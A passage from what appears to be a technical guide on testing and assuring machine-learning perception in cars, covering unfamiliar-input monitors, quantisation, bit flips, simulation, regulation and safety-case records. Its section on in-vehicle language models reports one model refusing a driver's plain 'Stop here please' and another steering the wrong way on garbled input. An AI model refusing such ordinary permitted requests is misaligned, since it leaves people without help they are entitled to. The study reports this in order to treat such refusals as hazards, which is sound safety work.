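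A related method, conformal risk control, can set the detection threshold. With n encounters, the team picks the highest threshold at which (misses + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than the permitted miss rate. For a limit of 1% and 299 encounters, the team may accept two misses, whereas the earlier test allowed none. The guarantee is weaker than that of the earlier test, which limits the chance of passing a detector whose miss rate is above 1%. With conformal risk control, the miss rate would average at most 1% if the team repeated the whole procedure many times, but any one detector could exceed it.

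### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs calculates a score for each frame and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. These are common choices:

| Score | Calculation | Sign of an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Highest class probability, such as 0.5 out of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Low value |
| Energy | −ln Σ e^(raw class score) | High value |
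| Mahalanobis distance | Distance of the network's internal features from their training average, relative to their normal spread | Large distance |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Distance to, for example, the fifth most similar training image | Large distance |
| Feature residual | Part of the internal features that the main patterns of the training data cannot reproduce | Large residual |

For a single feature with a training average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 11 has a Mahalanobis distance of 3.

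Two monitors are often compared by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a random unfamiliar frame gets a higher alarm score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC does not depend on how rare unfamiliar frames are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar frames, raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones, and one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar. A million frames then include 1,000 unfamiliar ones, of which it catches 950. It also raises 49,950 false alarms:

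950 / (950 + 49,950) = 1.9%

With a 5% false-alarm rate, only about one alarm in 54 is right. At 20 frames per second, the monitor would raise roughly 3,600 false alarms an hour. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095% for half the alarms to be right.

Counting frames exaggerates the problem somewhat, because snow lasts for minutes and the monitor can wait for several alarms in a row, although waiting delays detection. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) therefore evaluates a monitor by its detection delay and its mean time to a false alarm. If false alarms occurred independently on 5% of frames, the mean time to a false alarm would be one second.

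### What recent monitors achieve

A detector can fail on familiar images and work on unfamiliar ones. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, used three unfamiliarity scores to predict whether a YOLO detector would miss a person in everyday photographs. The scores' AUROC was between 0.525 and 0.543, close to chance. The paper's own monitor, which compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model, reached 0.929, but unlike the three scores, it was trained on examples of missed people.

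When this monitor rejected doubtful images, at a setting meant to give 5% false alarms, the share of people detected in the remaining images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. On images with bad weather the gain was smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, including sketches and cartoons, the average rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%, although the paper's conclusion gives 85% for familiar and unfamiliar images alike. These percentages exclude people in rejected images, so an assessor should also ask how many there were, because a car still has to handle a crowded street when the monitor rejects the image of it.

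Monitoring a detector over several frames makes its misses slightly easier to catch. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a lidar detector that missed at least one object ahead in 15.25% of test frames. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor also had to flag 75.9% of the frames without one. About 18% of its alarms would then be right, compared with 15% if it flagged every frame. The detector's own confidence predicted misses worse than chance, probably because frames with misses contain more objects, and so more high scores. *TRIM* presents the monitor as a supporting signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

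Rule-based monitors check outputs instead of internal features. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a monitor with the rule that the detector's confidence in a pedestrian within 30 metres must exceed 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult CARLA runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke this rule 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. In 100 ordinary runs, the monitor raised no false alarms.

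Those figures are better than the others, but the task was easier, because the monitor checked the same rule that defined a failure. It detected when a tracked pedestrian vanished in glare, but it would miss a pedestrian whom the detector had never found. In both missed failures, the detector had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a rule against this, but it depends on the object's true class, which is unavailable to a car on the road. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% per run. If a run were 1 km long, that would allow 36,000 false alarms per million km, whereas the pedestrian detector is allowed to brake unnecessarily only once in that distance.

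### What the car should do on an alarm

Yang and Wang distinguish three responses. A fail-safe car stops in a controlled way, a fail-operational one switches to a backup, and a fail-degraded one continues with reduced performance, for instance by slowing down and alerting the driver. Each has risks. Stopping in a traffic lane can cause a rear-end collision, and a backup that uses the same camera may be blinded by the same glare. Slowing down is often the mildest choice for an automated driving system. At the braking rate assumed earlier, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the stopping distance from about 12 metres to 4.3.

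Researchers have tested the monitors that detect problems more than the vehicle responses those monitors should trigger. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes one monitor that compares different perception models and another that flags unknown scenes. Both are meant to trigger a switch to a fallback. The evaluation was qualitative, covered each monitor separately and did not validate the switch.

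The pedestrian detector should never brake because of an unfamiliarity alarm alone, as nearly all such alarms would be false. Nor should each alarm turn the function off, because that would remove protection in about one frame in 20. Instead, when, say, 80 of the last 100 frames trigger the alarm, the car could tell the driver that pedestrian braking is limited and store some images for the developers. Whether the function stays active in snow should depend on how often it brakes without cause there. To evaluate this approach, the team needs to measure on recorded drives the share of missed encounters that came after a timely warning, and the time per 1,000 hours in which the car warned the driver for no reason.

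### The battery estimator as a simpler case

The neural network that estimates a battery's charge has only three inputs (voltage, current and temperature), so testers can disturb it far more systematically than a camera system. Skoglund and colleagues used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. It makes each estimate from 300 successive readings of these inputs, scaled to between 0 and 1 and stored as 64-bit numbers. Each simulated fault kept one bit stuck for a whole discharge, and together the faults covered 62 of the 64 bits in each input.

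Errors in a number's last digits hardly mattered, but errors in its exponent, which sets its size, could change the estimate greatly. Holding the eleventh bit of the voltage at 1 made a significant difference only below about 44% charge, so a test on a full battery would have missed the problem. That bit is already 1 for readings above 0.5, but below 0.5 the fault can raise a reading from 0.3 to 1.2. A simple range check would catch the 1.2, but not a tenth bit held at 0, which turns 0.8 into a plausible 0.05.

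Skoglund and colleagues propose a monitor, written in ordinary code, that blocks the network's output when voltage and temperature indicate danger, but they have not yet tested it. Faults in the voltage input shifted the network's estimate most, and the monitor also depends on voltage. One broken sensor could therefore cause errors in both the network and the monitor unless the monitor has a separate measurement.

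Another weakness is that the experiment reports the size of the errors but not their direction. Underestimating the charge is the dangerous error because it can lead to overcharging. The network was also trained on data from six discharge cycles, although overcharging happens while the battery charges. An assessor should therefore ask for the largest underestimate during charging, with the monitor running.

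## Testing the deployed model and the whole vehicle

Developers train the pedestrian detector on powerful graphics processors, but the car runs a converted copy on a much smaller chip. The conversion can change which pedestrians the detector finds, so the team tests the converted copy first. It then tests the whole vehicle, because a car with a perfect copy can still fail to brake in time.

### What changes between training and the car

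A trained model usually stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number (FP32). Engineers may compress the model, for instance by removing weights close to zero. They then often quantise it, replacing the 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers (INT8), which can take only 256 values. With a step size of 0.02, a weight of 0.537 becomes the integer 27, which represents 0.54. The converter chooses step sizes for the network's intermediate results by running a few hundred calibration images through the network. Finally, a compiler rearranges the calculations to suit the chip.

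Automotive SPICE, the scheme for assessing suppliers' processes, therefore expects the supplier to test the trained model, derive the deployed model from it, and then test the deployed model, according to Eclipse S-CORE's *MLE.4 Machine Learning Model Testing*.

Comparing the accuracy of the original and converted models is a weak test. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted five public models with four common tools. The 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision changed no decisions. Four INT8 conversions of image classifiers kept accuracy within one percentage point but changed between 2.42% and 4.07% of decisions. The conversion that changed the most decisions corrected 102 of the original model's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so accuracy fell by 0.15 points. Repeating it with different calibration images produced a model whose decisions differed from the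 first converted model's on 3.44% of images. The version record should therefore include the calibration images as well as the training data.

The processor can also change a model's output. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran one INT8 classifier, with identical step sizes, on several processors. Two processors that used the same integer routines agreed on all 1,000 images, while pairs with different routines agreed on 958 to 965. This complicates redundancy, because two computers of different design would disagree on about 4% of images even when neither is faulty. The FP32 version chose the same class on every processor. *MLVC* (2026) found no pair of graphics or AI processors with identical outputs, but the two results are compatible because *MLVC* compared raw numbers from a video codec and Shin compared only the winning class.

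Some failures are far larger. Shin quantised a model with outside tools, then compiled and ran it on a Qualcomm chip. No error message appeared, but the model's accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005.

Most of these measurements come from classifiers, and detectors may do worse. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) found lower agreement for detection models after compilation, often because post-processing put boxes in a different order or broke ties differently. The camera's processing can also change the result. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an experiment on mobile devices in which differences in factors such as image compression led to conflicting classifications for 14–17% of images.

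### Measuring the difference

The team should run the trained and deployed versions of the detector on the same recorded encounters and count the results that change. At a threshold of 0.5, the trained version missed three of 1,000 validation encounters. Suppose the deployed version also misses three, but only one of them is an encounter the trained version missed. The miss rate is still 0.3%, although the results of four encounters have changed. If both new misses are children at night, the team has a problem that it can't detect from the miss rate alone.

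When a conversion preserves accuracy, the decisions it changes are mostly those where the original model's top options were nearly tied. Rane used this to build a quick check from the 200 training images with the smallest gap between the two most probable classes. The check flags a converted model if its decision changes on any of these images. It caught all 40 image-model versions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions, and it raised no false alarms on exact conversions. A random set of 200 images caught 95% of the 40 versions. For the pedestrian detector, the equivalent set would be pedestrians whose best score is close to 0.5. The check is suitable for every new build, but it can't replace a measured miss rate because it contains only borderline cases.

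Quantisation can also shift all the scores. If it lowered them by 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 on the quantised model would be equivalent to a threshold of 0.55 on the original. The team should therefore use the deployed version both to set the threshold and to run the final test encounters.

When a converted model performs worse, the cause may be a porting bug rather than reduced precision. In *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026), a detector of damaged buildings lost 3.24 points after its developers moved it to an embedded chip. They suspected a porting bug because the loss appeared at 16-bit precision and only in the version with an extra image-alignment step. Testing after each conversion step makes such a bug much easier to find.

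### Latency and memory

At 50 km/h, 100 milliseconds of extra latency makes the car travel about 1.4 metres further before it brakes. A car that would have stopped just short of a pedestrian instead hits them at about 17 km/h.

Testers should measure the delay from the moment the camera captures the image until brake pressure builds, because the network's calculation may be only a small part of it. On one chip that Shin tested, a detector needed 9 milliseconds to compute its output and almost 22 to move it to the main processor. Extra processor cores did not help, because they all shared the same connection. Quantisation does not always make a network faster. It made the same classifier 2.1 times faster on one processor but 1.8 times slower on another that lacked a suitable instruction.

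Shin reports mostly median times, which are of little use for emergency braking, where the longest delay matters. No finite test is certain to include that delay. If none of the 72,000 frames in an hour arrives late, the team can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three late frames an hour, and even that assumes late frames occur independently. The team should try to cause delays by testing with a crowded street in view, every other function running and the chip hot. It should also record the longest run of late frames, because ten in a row, at 50 milliseconds each, can lose half a second.

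Memory needs a similar worst-case measurement, which compares peak total use with the chip's capacity. A network's 25 million weights take up 100 megabytes in FP32 and 25 in INT8, but intermediate results and the other functions on the chip also need space.

### Corrupted weights

Radiation or a voltage disturbance can flip a bit in memory. *AFarePart* (2025) distinguishes faults in the data passing through a network from faults in its stored weights. A fault in the data may affect only a single frame, but a corrupted weight affects every frame until the car reloads that weight.

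The size of the error depends on which bit flips and on the number format. In FP32, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In INT8, flipping the top bit of a weight stored as 3 turns it into −125, a large but bounded error.

Standard error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit in a block of data, but not two. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) therefore flipped pairs of bits in driver-assistance networks and ran the damaged networks in a closed-loop simulator. The cars accelerated dangerously, left their lanes and collided. The experiment searched for the most harmful bits and the worst moments to flip them, so it doesn't measure how often a random fault would cause these failures.

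For the pedestrian detector, the team can inject both random and deliberately harmful bit flips, then measure the share that the car detects before they cause a missed encounter. That share depends heavily on how often the car checks its weights. If it compares them with a stored checksum once a minute, a corrupted detector could process up to 1,200 frames before the next check, while an encounter lasts only about 26 frames.

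### From recorded drives to the road

After testing the component, the team tests the vehicle. In an open-loop test, the team replays recorded data, so the software's actions don't affect what comes next. In a closed-loop test, each action changes the images that follow.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded drives | How the deployed model handles real images, in exactly repeatable runs | What happens once the car departs from the recorded drive |
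| Closed-loop simulation | How errors build up, including in scenarios too dangerous to stage | Whether real sensors, tyres and people behave the same way |
| Hardware-in-the-loop: the final computer with simulated inputs | Real timing and the response to injected faults | The effects of real optics and brakes |
| Test track | Whether the real car stops for a dummy | The variety of real streets and pedestrians |
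| Public road | Unnecessary braking, and how often each condition occurs | Enough dangerous encounters to measure a low miss rate |

No single row is sufficient, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposed global UN regulation that would require virtual, track and road tests together.

Replay is more useful for the pedestrian detector than for an automated driving system, because the detector doesn't affect the camera's view until the car brakes. The recording is valid only up to that point. Braking tips the front of the car downwards, and if the changed view made the detector lose the pedestrian, the car might release the brakes. Only a closed-loop or track test would reveal this.

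In many closed-loop simulators, other road users don't react to the car under test. *DriveE2E* (2025), for example, generates new images for the test car but moves other road users along recorded paths. This keeps their movements realistic and repeatable, but a recorded car won't slow down when the test car brakes in front of it, so the simulator can't be used to test whether unnecessary braking would cause a rear-end collision.

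### Measures for the whole vehicle

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Runs with a collision ÷ all runs, with the impact speed | A count of at-fault collisions depends on the rule for assigning fault |
| Time to collision | Distance ÷ closing speed; lowest value in the run | It assumes that nobody changes speed |
| Required deceleration | Speed² ÷ (2 × remaining distance); highest value in the run | A value that is easy to reach on a dry road may be impossible on a wet one |
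| Rule violations | Number per run or kilometre, by type | A total treats a red light like a minor offence |
| Success in reaching a safe stop | Runs that end in a safe stop ÷ runs with an injected failure | A car that stops in a fast lane may count as a success |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines the time to collision with a crossing pedestrian as the distance to the pedestrian's line of movement divided by the car's speed.

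A safe stop ends in what the regulation calls a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The pedestrian detector doesn't need this measure because the driver stays in charge. But its developers could use two of the regulation's track tests. In one, a pedestrian target crosses at 5 km/h. In the other, the car must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid.

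Research benchmarks often merge these measures into one driving score, so the weights should be checked closely. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator, multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* gives the factors as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.70 for driving too slowly. Under one version of the rules, slow-driving penalties accumulate, so two of them (0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49) lower the score more than hitting a pedestrian does. Scoring is stricter in the challenge that *Lao Siji* (2026) describes, which uses AlpaSim, a newer simulator built from real scenes. A run there scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres from its route. With either scoring method, a safety assessor should ask for the collisions separately.

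### Whether replay scores predict driving

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives two reasons for caution about replay, which developers would like to rely on because it requires far fewer resources than simulation. A recording contains only the situations that a human driver got into, but a planner's small errors can lead the vehicle into others. A replay score may also penalise a safe path just because the human chose a different one.

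The oldest replay measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, is a poor predictor of how well a system drives. Across seven methods, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* found a rank correlation of −0.36 between this distance and the driving score, which could easily be due to chance. UniAD, the method that stayed closest to the human path, had the second-lowest driving score.

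The NAVSIM benchmark does better. It simulates each planned path for four seconds against recorded traffic and checks whether the vehicle collides or leaves the road, how much progress it makes and how comfortable the ride is. Across eight methods, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score. The exceptions still matter for safety. SafeDrive, for example, had the best collision score on replay but came fifth in simulation. The paper attributes this to penalties for driving slowly, but it also says that the version of the score it used mostly reports speed separately. Whatever the reason, a driving score that rewards progress is a poor test of whether replay predicts collisions. Repeated runs of the same model can also differ by about five points, which is more than the gap between some methods ranked next to each other.

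*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced NAVSIM's second version, has a larger sample. The method first scores a four-second plan on real images. It then scores the planner again on artificial images from nearby positions the car might have reached, giving most weight to those closest to where the plan ended. Across 83 planners, the correlation with closed-loop results was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the first stage alone. Each scenario needed about 13 runs of the planner, instead of the 80 needed for closed-loop simulation. But these planners received perfect information about their surroundings, so the correlation doesn't account for camera errors. The sample also included very crude planners, such as ones that hold a constant speed, which probably raised the correlation. The paper does not claim that these scores predict performance on real roads.

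High scores on the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark no longer distinguish the best systems. In *DriveZero* (2026), a camera-based model scored 95.3 on it, above the human driver's 94.8. On the harder second version, the best score in March 2026 was 56.6 out of 100, from a planner with perfect information. Closed-loop results also leave much room for improvement. In June 2026, *TerraTransfer* (2026) reported a best result of 0.490 out of 1 in its comparison on HUGSIM, which lets planners drive through reconstructed real scenes.

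Closed-loop tests also reveal differences in how planners drive that replay cannot. In *WorkIng* (2026), two planners drove through simulated roadworks and their driving scores differed by only 0.02, but one got further by driving more aggressively and the other broke fewer rules. On replay, both would have made the same progress as the recorded vehicle. Replay is therefore good for rejecting weak candidates quickly, but the choice between two strong ones should be based on closed-loop tests.

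### Scenario coverage and rare events

Scenario-based testing puts the vehicle through specified situations instead of accumulating kilometres. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as a child running out from behind a parked car. A logical scenario gives each parameter a range and a distribution, such as a car speed of 10 to 60 km/h. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as a car speed of 43 km/h with the child 17 metres ahead.

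Scenario coverage is the share of these parameter ranges, or of their combinations, that the tests have reached. As with datasets, teams usually cover only pairs of values, and they can still miss anything nobody thought to list. ISO 21448 therefore separates known hazardous scenarios, which engineers can test directly, from unknown ones, which they have to look for.

Random sampling seldom reaches the rare combinations. Importance sampling deliberately tests them more often, then corrects the result by giving each run a weight:

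weight = share of real encounters ÷ share of test encounters

Suppose 1% of real encounters happen in heavy rain on an unlit road, but half of 1,000 simulated encounters do. The detector misses 50 of the 500 pedestrians in the rain and one of the other 500. The raw miss rate, 5.1%, is far too high. The weights are 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for the rainy encounters and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for the others, so the estimate for the road is:

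(50 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) / 1,000 = 0.3%

An ordinary random sample of 1,000 encounters would have included only about ten in heavy rain, too few to measure a 10% miss rate. But the corrected rate depends on the estimated frequency of heavy rain, and rises to 0.49% if heavy rain actually makes up 3% of encounters rather than 1%. It also depends on the single miss in ordinary conditions, which accounts for two-thirds of the corrected rate at the 1% estimate. A test with too few common situations can therefore give a very uncertain rate, however many rare ones it includes.

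Other methods search for failures without estimating a rate. Hodge and colleagues use one language model to propose scenarios and a second to criticise them. A simulator runs the resulting scenarios, and the system then either varies those that caused problems or tries new ones. Nobody knows how often these invented scenarios occur on the road, so the share that end in failure does not measure risk. Each failure is still worth turning into a logical scenario, for which engineers can estimate a frequency.

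### How a simulator earns trust

A simulator needs its own tests, and the most direct is to repeat track runs in it. Suppose the team measures how far from the dummy the car comes to rest:

| Run | Track | Simulator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 m | 2.6 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 | 1.4 m | 2.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 3 | 3.0 m | 3.1 m | 0.1 m |
| 4 | 0.6 m | 1.5 m | 0.9 m |
| 5 | 1.9 m | 2.1 m | 0.2 m |

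The simulated car stops too early in every run, by 0.5 metres on average, despite the high correlation of 0.96. The root mean square error, which gives large differences more weight, is 0.59 metres. An assessor should ask for these error measures as well as the correlation. The team could recalibrate the simulated brakes, or require the simulated car to stop at least a metre from the pedestrian. Five runs would be too few in practice, and dry-road runs could not justify using the simulator for rain.

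Regulation 2022/1426 requires a credibility assessment of the simulator. The assessment covers what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the ODD. The manufacturer checks the code, finds out which parameters affect the results most, and compares simulated and real values, such as detection rates and the moment braking starts. It also has to estimate the uncertainty of the results and add safety margins where necessary. All of this goes into a "simulation handbook", and the approval authority may carry out its own physical tests.

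The European Commission sets no minimum level of agreement. The manufacturer chooses a tolerance and justifies it for the purpose of the test, so an assessor has to judge the justification as well as the result. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added tests for automated valet parking but did not change these principles. The UN rules of June 2026 also require virtual test tools to meet credibility criteria, according to UN News. The pedestrian detector falls outside the EU regulation, but its developers could follow the same steps.

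Simulated images need a separate check. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* tested an end-to-end planner, trained on real images, on real and reconstructed views from the same positions. On the reconstructed views, the planning score barely changed, from 62.3 to 61.0, but the score for recognising roads, walkways and vehicles fell from 46.0 to 37.6. This simulator may be good enough for testing a planner, but the recognition score is the relevant one for testing a pedestrian detector, and it didn't include pedestrians.

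### End-to-end driving

An end-to-end model plans a path directly from camera images without producing detections the team can count, so a permitted miss rate for the detector can't be applied. The limit for the whole car still applies, so the team has to gather evidence from the car's behaviour. One useful test is to run the same scene with and without a pedestrian and count how often the planned path fails to change when it should.

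Some end-to-end models also produce a map of their surroundings, which helps engineers find faults, but an accurate map is poor evidence of safe driving. When the experiment on reconstructed images moved the planner away from the human driver's path, the map score fell only from 37.6 to 36.9, while the planning score fell from 61.0 to 44.2.

Developers increasingly test these models in world models, which generate the next images in response to each action. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports better collision rates, scenario completion and time to collision after further training in a world model. Part of the gain may come from learning the generator's quirks, since both the training and the test used generated scenes. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a similar training loop and reports that internal road testers noticed improvements, but gives no road-test figures.

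Results for a system already on the road also need careful interpretation. openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in their cars. *Lao Siji* includes tests of the shipped openpilot model with its weights unchanged. The model can't take a route as input, so the testers fed each navigation command into its input for intended turns. The score therefore measures openpilot in an unusual role. Regulators are still working out their approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group has put end-to-end systems on its agenda.

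### Language models in vehicles

A language model adds problems that no perception metric covers. The 2026 appraisal *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, by researchers at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tested Talk2Drive, open-source software that turns spoken requests into driving commands. The researchers spoke 30 requests to each of four models, all since superseded, and measured the time from speech to command:

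| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | not given for the whole chain | 105 s |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 25 metres in 1.8 seconds and almost 1.5 kilometres in 105 seconds. The paper concludes that models which reason step by step before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. That conclusion is too broad, because it rests on one such model and an abandoned attempt with a second, but the delays rule out this set-up for any urgent manoeuvre.

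The other concern was value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines partly as behaviour that matches the expected human intent. When a driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. In another run, the speech software transcribed a request to slow down and move right as an empty text, and Claude Opus 4.5 ordered a lane change to the left. Thirty requests are enough to show that such failures happen, but too few to estimate how often.

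The models' choices agreed with a simple keyword rule in 57% to 70% of cases. This isn't an accuracy figure, because the rule was sometimes wrong, such as when it chose a lane change to the left for "Please speed up".

The researchers propose treating four kinds of event as hazards: very long delays, refusals, commands based on garbled speech, and commands of the wrong type, such as steering when the driver asked for a change of speed. A team can count each of them over a large set of requests, along with silence and background conversation. A request to stop is simple enough for ordinary code to recognise, so the car can respond without waiting for the language model.

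## Assembling the safety case and deciding on release

By the end of vehicle testing, the pedestrian detector's team has requirements, labelled images, model versions and test reports. To justify putting the function on the road, the team still needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence comes from the records of the earlier steps, so the team first checks that it has them all.

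### The full list of records

Carmakers use Automotive SPICE to rate how well their suppliers develop products. VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE PAM v40* (2023) sets out version 4.0, which has five processes for machine learning: requirements (MLE.1), architecture (MLE.2), training (MLE.3), model testing (MLE.4) and data management (SUP.11). Each process has a list of records that an assessor can ask to see. The table combines these records with the work products of ISO/PAS 8800, which it describes by the subject of each clause.

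| Record | Origin | Step | Question it answers | Characteristic it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML requirements, including data requirements | MLE.1 | Requirements | What must the component achieve, and on which data? | All, through a limit for each |
| Analysis of the operating environment | MLE.1 | Requirements | Can the chip and the neighbouring software cope? | Time behaviour |
| AI safety requirements | ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements | Which limits follow from the vehicle's hazards? | Functional correctness, robustness, fairness |
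| Safety plan | ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements | Who is responsible for each safety activity? | All |
| Data management system | SUP.11 | Data | Where did each image come from, and what is its status? | Reproducibility |
| Data quality approach | SUP.11 | Data | How does the team find wrong labels and bias? | Functional correctness, fairness |
| Collected and processed ML data | SUP.11 | Data | Do the data match the data requirements? | Generalisation, fairness |
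| Dataset lifecycle and requirements specification | ISO/PAS 8800 | Data | What must each dataset contain, and who maintains it? | Generalisation, robustness |
| Dataset safety analyses and evidence from each phase | ISO/PAS 8800 | Data | Which gaps in the data could cause harm? | Robustness, fairness |
| ML architecture | MLE.2 | Training | Which network and which surrounding code does the team use? | Time behaviour |
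| Hyperparameters (the settings for training) | MLE.2, MLE.3 | Training | Could another team repeat the training? | Reproducibility |
| Training and validation approach | MLE.3 | Training | When does training stop, and how does the team choose a model? | Generalisation |
| Training and validation dataset | MLE.3 | Training | Which images shaped the model? | Generalisation, fairness |
| Trained model | MLE.3 | Training | Which exact weights did the team test? | Reproducibility |
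| Evidence of confidence in tools | ISO/PAS 8800 | Training, integration | Could a training or conversion tool have damaged the model? | Functional correctness |
| ML test approach | MLE.4 | Testing | Which scenarios count, how often, and what is a pass? | Robustness |
| ML test dataset | MLE.4 | Testing | Did these data stay out of training? | Generalisation |
| ML test results | MLE.4 | Testing, integration | Do the trained and deployed models meet the limits? | Functional correctness, robustness, trustworthy confidence scores |
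| Deployed model | MLE.4 | Integration | Is the version in the car the one the team tested? | Functional correctness, time behaviour |
| Design measures | ISO/PAS 8800 | Integration | Which safeguards catch the model's errors? | Fault tolerance, recognition of unfamiliar inputs |
| AI system test results | ISO/PAS 8800 | Integration | Do the model and its safeguards work together? | Fault tolerance, time behaviour |
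| Safety analysis of the AI system | ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements to integration | Which errors remain, and what could they cause? | All |
| Consistency evidence | MLE.1 to MLE.4 | Requirements to integration | Do linked records agree with each other? | All |
| Communication evidence | All five SPICE processes | Requirements to integration | Did the people affected receive the results? | Transparency between teams |
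| Assurance argument | ISO/PAS 8800 | Release | Why does the evidence justify release? | All |
| Plan for operation | ISO/PAS 8800 | Operation, update | How will the manufacturer notice that a claim has failed? | Monitorability |

### What a SPICE rating leaves out

A SPICE assessor rates the supplier's process, and a good process can still produce a poor detector. The entry level is also low. According to UL's *Automotive SPICE Pocket Guide*, a process reaches capability level 1 once the assessor judges that the supplier has achieved more than 50% of it. Level 2 requires more than 85%, and the process must also be properly managed. MLE.4 has six outcomes, so if an assessor weighted them equally, a supplier could reach level 1 by achieving four, without ever testing the deployed model. The guide also maps the SPICE processes to ISO 26262 and shows no counterpart for the five machine-learning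 processes.

*Critical Analysis of ASPICE® 4.0 Machine Learning Engineering Process Requirements* (Lami and Falcini, 2026) compares the new machine learning processes in ASPICE 4.0 with current development practice. The analysis treats version 4.0 as a first baseline and is intended to help improve it.

Much could be improved. Robustness appears only in notes, which are optional. The test data must stay out of training, but new pictures of the same streets would satisfy that rule. Earlier experiments on leakage showed how much such a split can inflate a model's test results. The traceability rules link the training data to the data requirements, but they don't link a trained model to the exact version of the data used to train it. A team has to add that link through its configuration management.

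Version 4.1 is a minor update. VDA QMC's April preview, *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026), keeps all five processes. However, Harman (2026) announced in *Automotive SPICE 4.1* that the new version would drop the practice of setting resource consumption objectives for the ML architecture. VDA's *Automotive SPICE Guidelines* (2026), which assessors have been able to use since July, are based on version 4.1. Emergency braking depends on getting each result in time, so the pedestrian detector's team should keep its limits on memory and processing time as ML requirements, even if the assessor doesn't ask for them.

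### Following one hazard through the records

An assessor can use the traceability links between these records to follow a hazard through to its test results. For the pedestrian detector, one chain could look like this, with illustrative figures as before:

1. Hazard: the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path.
2. Vehicle target: at most one harmful miss per 10 million km, which permits the system to miss 1% of encounters.
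3. ML safety requirement: the ML component misses at most 0.8% of encounters within the ODD.
4. Data requirement: 1,000 independent test encounters, half of them at night, none from streets in the training data.
5. Dataset: a numbered version of the test set, with the place, date and labelling history of each encounter.
6. Test result: the deployed model, at a confidence threshold of 0.5, misses three of the 1,000.

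A detector exactly at the 0.8% limit would do this well only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the requirement with 95% confidence if the team fixed the test plan beforehand.

The links also help when something changes. If the carmaker wants to add snow to the ODD, the team can follow the chain forwards to find a data requirement with no snow and a test result that no longer covers the claim. If engineers discover that 40 test encounters had wrong labels, they can follow the chain backwards to see which requirements have lost supporting evidence.

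A team can report the share of requirements that have a linked test result, but a high share is easy to reach. VDA QMC warns, in nearly every engineering process, that linked information is not necessarily consistent. For example, a requirement for missed encounters might link to a report of average precision per frame. The tool would then show a complete chain even though the requirement had no evidence. In *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton (2025) count the systematic specification of traceable requirements among the most significant challenges in assuring machine learning components.

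### Building the argument with AMLAS

A safety case contains claims, context, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out false, such as "the component misses at most 0.8% of encounters". The context specifies what the claim covers, such as the model version, camera and ODD. Evidence is a record, such as the report on the 1,000 encounters. The argument gives the reasons why the evidence is enough to accept the claim, and teams leave it out more often than the other parts.

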